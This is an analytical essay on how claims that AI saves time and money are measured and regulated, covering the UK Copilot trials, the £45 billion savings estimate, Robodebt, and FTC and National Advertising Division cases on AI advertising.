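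Some executives who promoted AI have noticed the problem. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, told employees in 2025 that it expected all of them to use AI effectively. In September 2026, its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, warned that unreviewed AI output was shifting work to coworkers (Southern, 2026, *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*).

The best-known estimate of what poor AI-generated work costs employers comes from a 2025 survey of 1,150 American desk workers by researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a coaching company. They coined the word "workslop" for AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but does little to advance the task (quoted in Willison, 2025). About 40% of respondents had received some in the previous month, and they reported spending nearly two hours dealing with it. The researchers put the cost at $186 per employee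 per month, or $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. These two figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40% who had received workslop. For all 10,000 employees, the cost would be about $22 million a year.

In *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, the economist Jason Collins (2025) objected that the survey had no baseline. People sent one another poor work long before AI, and Collins wrote that he would certainly spend more than two hours a month on poor work done without AI. A careless employee who now sends a bad AI report might otherwise have written a worse one himself. The survey also asked only about bad AI work, so it counted the time people lost to workslop but not any time they saved because a colleague's AI-assisted report was clearer or arrived sooner. Respondents had to guess whether AI had produced the work. Collins is right that the $9 million can't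 be the net cost of AI, or even the extra cost of poor work.

The senders' own answers are harder to dismiss, because senders knew they had used AI and had little reason to exaggerate. In a follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”*, Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock (2026) reported that 53% of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low-effort or poor. The article blames managers who tell overworked staff to use AI without saying what for. That is plausible, but Robichaux runs BetterUp, which promotes its own platform as a remedy for such failures of leadership.

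Even a sender who knows that his report is poor may not know how much of other people's time it takes. If he saves an hour by letting AI write it, and eight colleagues each spend ten extra minutes working out what it means, the company loses 20 minutes overall. A survey of senders would count only the hour saved, and the workslop survey would count only the 80 minutes lost. To measure both, a company could randomly choose which teams get the AI tool and compare how long whole teams take to finish work that their customers accept.

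## What do governments count when they say AI saves time and money?

When governments justify buying AI, they often estimate how much staff time it will save. To turn a few minutes at one desk into a national figure, officials multiply:

value of time saved = minutes saved per task × tasks per person per year × number of staff × cost of a minute of their time

Suppose a ministry buys an AI assistant for 20,000 people. Each saves 26 minutes a day over 220 working days, and an hour of their time costs £25. Together they save 1.9 million hours a year, worth about £48 million. Licences cost £300 per person a year, or £6 million in total, so the ministry can report a return of eight to one.

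Yet the ministry's spending has gone up by £6 million, because it still pays 20,000 people the same wages. The saved time reduces spending only if the ministry employs fewer people, pays less overtime or stops hiring contractors. It improves service only if staff spend it on work the public needs. Multiplying the saved time by wages counts every minute at its full wage, whether or not any of this happens.

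In this example, the assistant pays for itself if staff spend about an eighth of the time it saves on work worth their wage, which seems achievable. That may satisfy a minister who wants shorter queues, but one who has promised to cut spending needs what British officials call cash-releasing savings, and has to say which costs will fall.

### Two reports on one assistant

From October to December 2024, the British government gave 20,000 staff in 12 organisations a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarises text inside programs such as Word and Outlook. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) explains that one of the 12 organisations, the Department for Business and Trade, had 1,000 licences in the trial.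 The department ran its own evaluation and found no evidence that time savings had improved productivity.

The 26 minutes came from a survey near the end of the trial, in which 7,115 users chose a range for their daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". Analysts took the middle of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged. They calculated that 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 days over a full working year. Nobody timed any work, and the survey had no comparison group. METR's trial of programmers showed that people can feel faster while working more slowly.

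The people who answered probably used Copilot more than those who didn't. Only 2% of respondents had never used it, whereas about 20% of licence holders in the trial had not used it in the previous 30 days. If those inactive users saved no time, the average across all licences falls to about 21 minutes.

The Government Digital Service said the savings were self-reported and advised readers to consult other research on what such numbers mean in practice. Others were less careful. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament (2025) called the methodology robust and linked the trial to better value for the taxpayer. Microsoft wrote of "a significant productivity boost when scaled across the public workforce".

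The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) relied mainly on diaries in which 300 staff recorded, for one week, each use of Copilot, how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The analysts then counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person didn't use what Copilot produced or did the task only because they had Copilot.

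| Use of Copilot | Average hours saved, as recorded | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Analysing data | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Making presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The corrections cut the average saving, weighted by how often people recorded each kind of use, from about an hour per use to a little under half an hour. Spread over all 300 people and five working days, the corrected saving is about 24 minutes per person per day, so the two studies give similar time savings. The similarity is partly luck, because the cross-government survey's figure includes no such corrections, and without them the diaries would have given nearly an hour a day.

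The headlines differed because the Department for Business and Trade also considered what happened after the time was saved. Some people told interviewers that they spent it on strategy or policy work, others on training sessions or a lunchtime walk. Colleagues without Copilot noticed no improvement in productivity. The headline of Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) included the words "time savings but no productivity improvement".

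That headline overstates the evidence. The department wrote that productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it had collected little data on it. The evaluation also included only six colleagues without Copilot, so its failure to find an effect on productivity is very weak evidence that there was none.

The department also watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without. Those with Copilot summarised reports in about 13 minutes instead of 42, and more accurately. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the others. In Excel they were slower and less accurate. Eleven people are too few to settle anything, but the slides show that counting only minutes would make inaccurate work look like a gain.

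The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on both earlier evaluations by adding a proper comparison group. Economists surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 colleagues without a licence, and adjusted for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. They estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is the best of the three figures, though staff had volunteered or been nominated for licences, nobody had measured their work beforehand, and the outcomes were again self-reported. At 19 minutes a day, the imaginary ministry's saving falls from £48 million to £35 million.

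None of the three studies measured the work itself, such as how long staff took to answer a letter or decide a case. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 300 of its licences to staff chosen at random, so it could have compared their finished work with that of similar people who were not chosen. It also left the tool's cost out of its published report because it was still assessing value for money.

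### Where the £45 billion came from

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (January 2025) gave a much larger figure for digital technology as a whole. It estimated that full digitisation could bring the public sector more than £45 billion a year in "unrealised savings and productivity benefits", or 4–7% of its spending. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the consulting firm Bain & Co. had delivered the review for the government.

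A minister later broke down the total in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). Automating routine tasks would bring £36 billion, moving services online £4 billion, and reducing fraud through digital checks £6 billion. Officials had analysed the civil service and scaled the results up to the wider public sector.

Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* gives more detail on the method, taken from a note that AI minister Feryal Clark sent to a committee of MPs. The original analysis was internal and covered central government, the health service and the police. Clark called the £36 billion a conservative estimate, with an upper bound of £72 billion. The upper bound would raise the total from £46 billion to £82 billion, which is probably why the review gave a range of 4–7%. She did not say when the savings would arrive,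 and said that departments still had to work out what the projects would cost.

Scaling up is the weakest part of this method. A tax office handles millions of similar forms, so software that saves a minute on each saves a lot of time. Nurses and teaching assistants spend much of the day with people, so a percentage worked out for office staff may not apply to them. The estimate could still be roughly right if the analysts allowed for such differences, but outsiders couldn't check whether they had.

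Nobody has published a figure for AI's share of the £45 billion. It could be most of the total or a modest part, because the £36 billion for automation includes gains from simplifying procedures, and some simplifications, such as abolishing a form, need no AI. According to Computer Weekly, Clark's note also estimated that using AI to streamline services could cut "current baseline spend" by 31%, but the article doesn't specify which spending that covers. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant, told MPs that AI had become synonymous with savings, although better design and older digital methods could also bring savings.

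An older estimate was narrower and easier to understand, because a reader could at least see which budget was supposed to shrink and by roughly how much. The Government Digital Service's *The Digital Efficiency Report* (2012) suggested that putting services online could save £1.7 billion to £1.8 billion a year of the £6 billion to £9 billion that government spent on transactions with the public.

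The £45 billion includes both savings that would release cash and benefits that would not, as a minister confirmed in a further answer published by Parallel Parliament. The minister gave no split between them and described the estimate as a way to "highlight the value at stake", which is a reasonable use for a rough number. But the UK government had announced it as more than enough to pay for every primary school in the country for a year, even though benefits such as civil servants spending their time on better work don't provide money for schools.

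The Treasury did not treat the £45 billion as money it could spend. A member of parliament asked why the government had left it out of the 2025 Spending Review, which sets departments' budgets. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), the minister replied that it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits.

### What Parliament found

Laura Gilbert, formerly the government's head of AI, told MPs in March 2025 that the method was "perfectly good" but the result was "a guess". She expected some large gains to come easily, followed by many small ones that might not justify the staff needed to achieve them. She doubted anyone would ever be able to announce that the £45 billion had been achieved.

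In *Rewiring the state* (2026), MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed the "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" under "hype", one of four barriers to digital reform. They argued that such figures damage the government's credibility, confuse and demoralise civil servants, and signal that over-optimism is rewarded more than honesty.

They also found that the government lacked the records to test its claim. The government replied that it couldn't publish what each public body spends on digital transformation each year because its financial systems don't allow it, according to UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026), which summarised the reply in October. A net saving is the gross saving minus that spending, so nobody can calculate it without the spending figure.

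The cost of government services is often unclear too. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in *Government services* (December 2025) that departments are neither required nor given enough incentive to work out detailed costs for individual services. If a department doesn't know what it costs to issue a licence before it adopts AI, it can't show afterward that AI reduced the cost.

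The Treasury had recognised part of the problem before either committee reported. Its *Performance review of digital spend* proposed helping departments develop ways to measure outcomes and plans to evaluate digital projects, so that later spending decisions would have better evidence. Responsibility has since become less clear. In July 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026), the prime minister merged the department that had published the £45 billion estimate with the one that had run the diary study, and moved digital policy to a third department.

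### When the public does the work

All three parts of the £45 billion are savings to the state. An estimate that counts only those savings can leave out the time citizens spend dealing with an office, so an office can make itself look efficient by giving citizens more to do.

In their 2018 book *Administrative Burden*, the American scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan divide the burdens of dealing with government into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what a programme offers and who qualifies. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and waiting. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and loss of control. Some of these burdens serve a purpose, such as preventing fraud, but agencies rarely include any of them in their accounts.

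Australia's Robodebt scheme imposed all three. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and relied on a comparison of two databases and simple division rather than modern AI. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figure covered the whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly income the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year. The computer would find A$1,000 of apparently undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing, and she could receive a demand to repay benefits she was fully entitled to.

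Officials had previously checked such mismatches themselves, often by asking employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they couldn't find the payslips, or never saw the letter, the office kept the averaged figure. This was a great improvement when measured by debts raised per official, but the office had passed the expensive part of the job to people who were often poor or ill.

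The scheme was also unlawful. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not validly raise a debt on averaged income alone. In 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million to 373,000 people, and it settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

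Robodebt failed even as a way to save money. Governments had budgeted for billions in savings, but the commission put the savings at about A$406 million and the cost of running the scheme and winding it back at about A$971 million. Those figures exclude the hours people spent looking for payslips and the distress of those who paid money they did not owe.

### Contracts that looked like savings

In early 2025 an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut federal spending, used a language model to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the program and published its findings that June. The program labelled contracts "munchable" if it classed them as unnecessary. It gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each document, and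 the model valued roughly 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands.

The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should simply follow the program's output, and people did review contracts before cancelling them. So we can't tell from the errors how many useful contracts the department lost. But even the correct value of a contract is not the amount saved by cancelling it. If a hospital cancels a $100,000 contract to maintain a scanner and then pays $80,000 for emergency repairs, it saves $20,000, but patients have to wait while the scanner is broken.

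In July 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 11 agencies had reported 282 uses of generative AI for 2024, up from 32 for 2023. These figures measure adoption. To find out whether the uses saved money, auditors would need to know what each task cost before, what it costs now, including checking the AI's output, and whether it created more work for anyone outside the agency.

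### What it costs to wait

Governments that make generous claims for AI have a serious argument that the present system also harms people. The UK government points out that nearly half of public services can't be accessed online, so people wait on hold or travel to council offices, while staff sort through letters. It argues in its policy paper on digital government that AI makes faster improvement possible after 15 years of uneven progress.

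Leaving citizens' time out of an estimate can therefore hide a benefit as easily as a burden. If a tool cuts the wait for a disability payment from ten weeks to six, the office may save almost nothing, but each claimant gets the money four weeks sooner. If the government delays the tool for a year to get perfect evidence, that year's claimants still wait ten weeks. Speed counts in a tool's favour only if the decisions are right, though, and the Robodebt letters arrived quickly but often claimed debts that people did not owe.

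Measuring only the time saved also leaves out some of what the Copilot users valued. In the Department for Business and Trade's study, neurodivergent staff were more satisfied with the tool than their colleagues were. One person with a hearing disability could take a sip of water in a meeting without worrying about missing something. A department that wants to keep such employees might find the licences worth buying even if nobody's output rose.

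Gilbert's easy gains are a good place to begin, because an office can often try a tool there with little risk. It could give the tool to half its teams, chosen at random, and count correctly settled cases, appeals, and the hours that staff and claimants spend on each case. If the tool works, half the claimants would benefit straight away, and after a few months the office would know whether to give it to everyone. Where a wrong decision could leave someone unable to pay their rent, the office should remain responsible for proving a debt, as Australia's was before 2015.

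## When does the law treat an incomplete claim as misleading?

A company that exaggerates an AI assistant's savings in an advertisement may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. The ban doesn't require every advertiser to state an objective, a measure or a baseline. A company that omits one risks violating the ban mainly when readers are likely to assume something the company can't support.

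### Evidence before the advertisement

The central requirement, called substantiation, is that an advertiser must have evidence that provides a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before the advertisement appears. In a policy statement that lawyers still cite, the FTC (1984) reasoned that anyone who states a fact about a product implies having grounds for it, and that customers would rely on the statement less if they knew there were none. If the advertisement mentions a kind of evidence, as in "tests prove", the advertiser must have at least that evidence.

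Suppose the seller of bot B, in the earlier example of two support bots, had advertised a 31% cut in total cost before anyone had counted the returning queries. Even if a later count confirmed the figure, the seller would have broken the rule. The FTC could still prosecute, though it may choose not to because its aim is truthful advertising.

How much evidence is reasonable depends on the product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of testing, and what experts in the field would expect. A guide to advertising law from the ANA (2024), an association of American advertisers, says the experts' view typically matters most. So a company selling software that reads scans will need much better evidence than one selling software that tidies emails.

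An advertiser also has to support what an advertisement implies. If Microsoft advertised its diagnostic system as "four times as accurate as doctors", it would need evidence comparing the system with doctors who had their usual books and colleagues, or would have to disclose that the doctors it tested had neither. The FTC's policy is to challenge an advertisement only over reasonable interpretations of it.

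### When praise becomes a fact

Advertisers don't need evidence for puffery. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, puffery covers statements that nobody could prove true or false, and exaggerations that nobody is likely to believe. "A better way to work" is probably puffery. It specifies no task, measure or baseline, so it makes no factual claim that could mislead a reader.

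Allowing vague praise is reasonable, since a ban would rule out most advertising, but it means that the least complete claims are often the safest. A company that publishes a number and the test behind it gives regulators something to check, while a rival that calls its model "smarter than ever" may not have to provide any evidence.

"Better" or "more efficient" becomes a factual claim once the advertisement includes something readers can test, such as a percentage, a named rival or a particular task. Context can also make the claim factual, as when "more efficient" appears next to a chart of electricity use and so becomes a claim about electricity. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as the world's most intelligent model might pass as opinion on its own, but it appeared with a row of benchmark scores, so a reader could fairly take it to mean that the model led on such tests.

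Even a loose superlative may need support. The National Advertising Division, a body that American advertisers set up to review one another's claims, examined Samsung's claim to have the "smartest" fridge. It found the claim supported, according to BBB National Programs' *Monthly Case Report* (2025), so it evidently treated the word as something to prove. The division was less satisfied with some of Samsung's energy-saving claims, because customers needed an app to get part of the savings and the advertising didn't always mention it. In another case, it recommended that a company selling water in cartons stop calling them the most renewable option in the water aisle.

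### Microsoft's Copilot and the word "say"

The National Advertising Division's most relevant case is *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) (Case 7390, closed 30 May 2025), which deals with claims on Microsoft's website about the assistant that British civil servants tried. The division opened the inquiry itself as part of its routine monitoring, without a complaint from a competitor.

| Microsoft's claim | Result |
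|---|---|
| Copilot can summarise files and draft new content | Supported |
| Copilot works with users' files, with no limits mentioned | No change recommended, because few users reached the limits |
| Copilot works "seamlessly" across data, and its Business Chat helps "in the flow of work" | Disclose what Business Chat can't do |
| 67%, 70% and 75% of users "say they are more productive" | Drop the claim or disclose its basis |
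| "Completing everyday tasks 29% faster" and four other claims | Withdrawn by Microsoft, not reviewed |

The percentages came from a survey of 885 people whose employers had bought Copilot. Some had used it for three to six weeks, some for seven to ten, and some for longer. They rated their agreement with statements about its benefits from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Microsoft reported that 67% said they were more productive over 6 weeks, 70% over 10 weeks and 75% over more than 10 weeks.

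Microsoft argued that perception matters because people have to see a benefit before they will use the tool and gain from it. The division accepted that the survey showed a perception of productivity, but held that it was not a "good fit" for an objective claim. People know that Copilot is meant to make them productive, which may influence their answers. The division also decided that the word "say" didn't make the claim a report of opinion, because Microsoft had attached exact percentages and time periods to it.

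That last reason is not very convincing. An exact percentage of people who hold an opinion is still a fact about opinion, and a survey is the right way to establish it, so Microsoft's sentence was literally true. The stronger reason is that Microsoft printed it in an article about time savings on a website that sold Copilot, where a reader would naturally conclude that Copilot makes most people more productive. METR's trial shows why that doesn't follow, since the programmers in it felt faster while working more slowly.

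The division didn't discuss two other weaknesses of the survey. The three groups were made up of different people, and anyone who disliked Copilot may have stopped using it before the tenth week, so the rise from 67% to 75% doesn't necessarily mean that users improve with practice. And someone who strongly agrees that she is more productive may have gained either two minutes or two hours a day.

Under the remedy, Microsoft could keep the numbers if it disclosed their basis, for instance by adding that 885 users had rated their own productivity. A manager could then decide how much weight to give such ratings.

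During the inquiry, Microsoft told the division that it had removed five claims about Copilot in the ordinary course of business and would not use them again. The claims were that users completed everyday tasks 29% faster, that they produced a first draft 43% faster, that Copilot saved 420 hours a day, that 71% of users said it saved them time on mundane tasks, and that its projected return on investment was 112% to 457% over three years. The division didn't examine the evidence for any of these claims, so the case didn't show whether they were true or false. For compliance purposes, though, the division treats them as if it had told Microsoft to drop them. At least one is meaningless without more detail, because 420 hours a day could be an hour each for 420 people or two and a half minutes each for 10,000.

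### What Microsoft was allowed to leave out

Some of the omissions were acceptable. The advertising didn't mention that Copilot could only summarise documents of up to 80,000 words and rewrite passages of up to 3,000. Microsoft's records showed that users rarely exceeded these limits and that few customers complained, so the division concluded that the limits didn't affect how people used the product. This is a good test for any incomplete claim, since a missing condition does little harm if it would hardly ever change the result.

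The division looked up "seamlessly" in a dictionary and decided that it implied continuous work with fewer manual steps, although the word sounds like puffery. Business Chat, the chatbot-like part of Copilot, could produce only text, so a user who wanted a Word document or slides had to copy the text into another program. Because Microsoft called everything "Copilot", customers might not realise that one version did less than another.

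Microsoft also used a version of the defence that specialists understand one another. It said its main readers were managers who buy software for companies, and that they could ask questions throughout a sale that typically took about nine months. The division replied that the website was public, that some of those buyers weren't technical, and that later conversations can't correct a misleading claim that drew a customer in. The division seems right, because strangers who find a web page don't share the context that close colleagues do.

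BBB National Programs' press release *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) led with the findings in Microsoft's favour. Microsoft welcomed those findings and promised to follow the division's recommendations, though it disagreed with the division about phrasing and what some claims implied.

It had no legal duty to do so. The advertising industry founded the division in 1971, and its decisions don't have the force of law. Regulators and claimants' lawyers do refer to them, as Fleischaker (2026) notes in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, an article for the law firm Holland & Knight. But the FTC has said it will judge each case for itself, whatever such a body decides.

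### A robot lawyer nobody had tested

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged that the company had promised an adequate substitute for a human lawyer without checking whether its chatbot worked at that level, and without hiring any lawyers to assess its documents and advice. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming without evidence that the service performs like a real lawyer. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

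For this charge, it was enough that the company had chosen a human lawyer as its baseline and never compared the chatbot with one. The FTC didn't have to prove that the chatbot was worse. Two other charges did allege that the company's claims were false. According to FTC letters to members of the public who had commented on the case, one concerned the claim that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the owner's email address.

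### Workado's 98%

Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy for a tool that tells whether a person or an AI program wrote a text, but the figure came from tests on a narrower task, detecting machine-written academic text. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had taken the underlying model from a public website. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis on detecting machine-written academic prose, and had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

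Workado's customers were mostly checking marketing copy and other plain writing. Workado told them that the detector was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia, and that it recognised text from several AI programs besides ChatGPT. The students had also published results for non-academic writing, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

These last two figures measure different things. Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly, while the 53.2% covers only texts that AI wrote. If half the texts in the test were AI-written and both figures came from the same run, the detector must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly:

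(53.2% + 95.8%) / 2 = 74.5%

A student afraid of a false accusation would care that the detector got 4% of human texts wrong, while an editor trying to catch AI-written articles would care that it missed 47% of AI texts. The FTC's complaint called the tool barely better than a coin toss. That is fair for a marketer who wants to know whether others will spot her AI-written copy, but a coin toss would also wrongly flag half of human texts, compared with the detector's 4%. The FTC's April 2025 press release wrongly called 53% the detector's accuracy rate, when it is the share of AI texts the detector caught.

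That slip doesn't justify Workado's claim, because 74.5% is also far below 98.3%. FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) sets out terms lasting 20 years. Workado may not make claims about how well its detection products work without competent and reliable evidence, and it must keep that evidence. The proposed order also required it to post a description of its evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The FTC approved the final order 3–0. The order binds only Workado, not other AI companies.

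### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC has kept bringing these cases through changes of government. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen begun in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI abilities. Many involved claims made to other businesses, which get the same protection as consumers. The agency has also charged suppliers who gave other companies misleading sales material to use.

In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 in total. It had accused them of deceiving customers about "Active Listening", a marketing service they promoted as AI-powered. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, notes that without a settlement the FTC would have had to win an administrative order and then bring a second case in federal court to get any money. That makes settling attractive to the agency, but the sums are small and might do little to deter a large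 company.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the commissioners decided that the alleged facts did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes their objection to condemning a technology because people might misuse it. This objection does not change the rule on substantiation, because the case did not require anyone to decide whether Rytr's advertising was true.

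A July 2026 proposal from the FTC comes closer to requiring companies to state their objectives. *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (FTC, 2026) suggests that an AI company may be deceiving customers if it steers its system's answers towards an undisclosed ideological objective, because customers expect the system to be accurate. Under the proposal, a company could avoid this by disclosing its aims, but it would have to make clear that it was putting them ahead of what customers had asked for or would expect.

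The proposal also has a political purpose. President Trump had ordered the FTC to address state laws that require changes to AI outputs, and the agency singled out Colorado's AI Act. The law firm ZwillGen objected in *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) that the FTC's statement is wrong about how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The second objection is strong because accuracy also depends on a task and a measure. When a novelist wants a plot or a customer wants a polite letter, there may be no accurate answer for the company to depart from. But the disclosure principle would be useful well beyond ideology. For example, a shopping assistant that favours its maker's products also serves an objective that the shopper didn't choose.

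### "Greener" than what?

Rules on environmental advertising address missing baselines more directly than general advertising law does. The FTC's 2012 Green Guides advise companies to make environmental comparisons clear and to have evidence for them. In one example, a maker of bathroom tiles advertises "20% more recycled content". Customers could take this as a comparison with the company's previous tiles or with its competitors' tiles, so the company should have evidence for both readings or say which one it means.

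Suppose an AI company advertises that its new model uses "40% less energy" per answer. The new model uses 0.30 watt-hours and the company's old one used 0.50, so the claim is true as a comparison between those two. But if a rival's model uses 0.25, the new model uses 20% more energy than the rival's, and the claim would mislead a customer comparing them. The company can fix this by adding "than our previous model."

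The FTC's Green Guides also cover true comparisons that exaggerate an improvement. In another example, a rug maker raises the recycled content of its rugs from 2% to 3% and advertises 50% more recycled content. The figure is correct, but customers will probably imagine a much larger change. The guides interpret the law but are not law, so the FTC would still have to show that a particular claim was deceptive.

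The UK's advertising code, which the Advertising Standards Authority applies, sets a similar rule for words such as "greener". An advertiser can justify such a word if it shows an overall environmental benefit over its earlier product or its competitors' products and makes the basis of the comparison clear. Environmental claims must also cover a product's full life cycle unless the advertisement states otherwise, and a claim about one stage must not mislead people about the total impact. A British advertisement that called Gemini "greener" because of Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt would therefore probably have to state that the figure excludes training.

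The code is self-regulatory, like the American division's decisions, but British consumer law backs it. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies that break that law up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

The European Union has gone furthest, with its February 2024 directive on empowering consumers for the green transition (Directive 2024/825). Member states had until 27 March 2026 to write it into national law, and the rules have applied since 27 September 2026. They ban companies from making generic environmental claims unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. The directive's introductory text lists "energy efficient" as an example of such a claim. A fridge maker may be able to rely on the EU's energy label as evidence, but that label doesn't cover chatbots.

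An AI company can still advertise a specific claim if it states the details clearly and prominently in the same place. "Energy-efficient assistant" is risky, while "uses 40% less electricity per answer than our 2025 model" is specific enough to check, though it must also be true. The directive also bans claims about a whole product that are true of only one part or aspect, and claims that a product is carbon-neutral based on emission cuts the seller has paid for elsewhere. These rules protect consumers, so they don't apply to a company that sells AI software only to other businesses.

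### Claims the rules don't reach

All these rules apply only when someone is trying to sell something. The National Advertising Division defines advertising broadly, as any paid commercial message meant to bring about a sale or persuade people of a product's value, and in the Copilot case it counted Microsoft's online support pages as advertising. A research paper doesn't usually count. The speedups that McGreivy and Hakim found had been measured against weak baselines in fluid mechanics broke no advertising rule, but a company that quoted one on a product page would have to defend it. Companies' technical reports are harder to classify because they both describe research and promote the resulting product. For research, the main checks are peer review and voluntary reporting standards.

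Advertising law does not cover ministers' speeches either. The British government was not selling a product when it announced £45 billion of savings, so no regulator could demand evidence in advance. MPs questioned the government instead, but only after publication.

Securities law covers what companies tell investors. Fleischaker reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission began bringing cases in 2024 against investment advisers who misrepresented their use of AI. Shareholders have also sued companies and their directors. But investors want to know about a company's profits and risks, so a statement can be complete enough for them and still omit whether the product works well for its users or who bears the costs.

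True claims with a narrow boundary are harder to deal with, but the FTC can act against omissions. The FTC's *Dietary Supplements*, an older guide for that industry, explains that an advertisement is deceptive if an omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. If the seller of bot A advertises 11 cents per closed query, and buyers take "closed" to mean "solved", the FTC might have a case.

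Suppose instead that the seller explains exactly what "closed" means and discloses that a third of closed queries come back. The firm buys the bot anyway because it wants a smaller bill and expects many dissatisfied customers to give up. The firm has no complaint under advertising law because nobody misled it, and neither do the customers, because nobody advertised the bot to them.

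## What should a claim of improvement disclose?

A seller who explains exactly what "closed" means has probably satisfied advertising law, but the buyer still has to work out which bot is the better purchase. ISO 14044, an international standard for environmental life-cycle assessment, requires more. It has special rules for studies that support a public claim about the "superiority or equivalence of one product versus a competing product". The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it, and it covers only environmental claims, but its reasoning fits most comparisons between AI systems.

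### Drying hands with paper or hot air

ISO 14044 requires a comparison to use the same functional unit for both products. In ISO 14040's example of hand drying, the study compares what paper towels and a hot-air dryer each use to dry the same number of hands, because a kilogram of towels can't be usefully compared with a kilowatt-hour of hot air. Many AI claims don't meet this requirement because they use prompts, tokens or pull requests as units, and one of these can provide far more useful service than another.

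The study must also draw equivalent boundaries around both products, so if it counts the factory that made the towels, it has to count the one that made the dryer. It must use data of equivalent quality and equivalent methods of dividing shared resource use, and report any remaining differences. An AI company, for instance, would have to decide how to divide the energy used to train a model among the prompts it later answers, and then apply the same method to the rival model.

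These two rules settle the argument between the sellers of the support bots. If cost is measured per solved problem and includes staff time, bot A costs $2.10 and bot B costs $1.45.

Finally, a public comparison has to pass a critical review by a panel of at least three people, chaired by an independent expert. The panel may include competitors and campaign groups. BSI's *Environmental management. Life cycle assessment. Critical review processes and reviewer competencies* describes a further standard on the skills reviewers need, individually and as a panel. A competitor has an incentive to object to a weak baseline, and a specialist in standard fluid mechanics programs would probably have caught many of the weak baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found. Review is more useful if it starts before the study is finished, because afterwards a reviewer can criticise a narrow boundary but can hardly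 change it.

ISO 14044 also forbids weighting in these studies. A company can't combine carbon, water and toxic waste into one score to claim its product is better, so if the product emits less carbon but uses more water, readers see both results. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index would break this rule. A complete ban seems unnecessary for AI benchmarks, because anyone can recalculate an index whose weights are published, but choosing weights still means choosing an objective.

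The procedure is harder to copy than the reasoning because a panel may need months, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model.

### What AI companies already report

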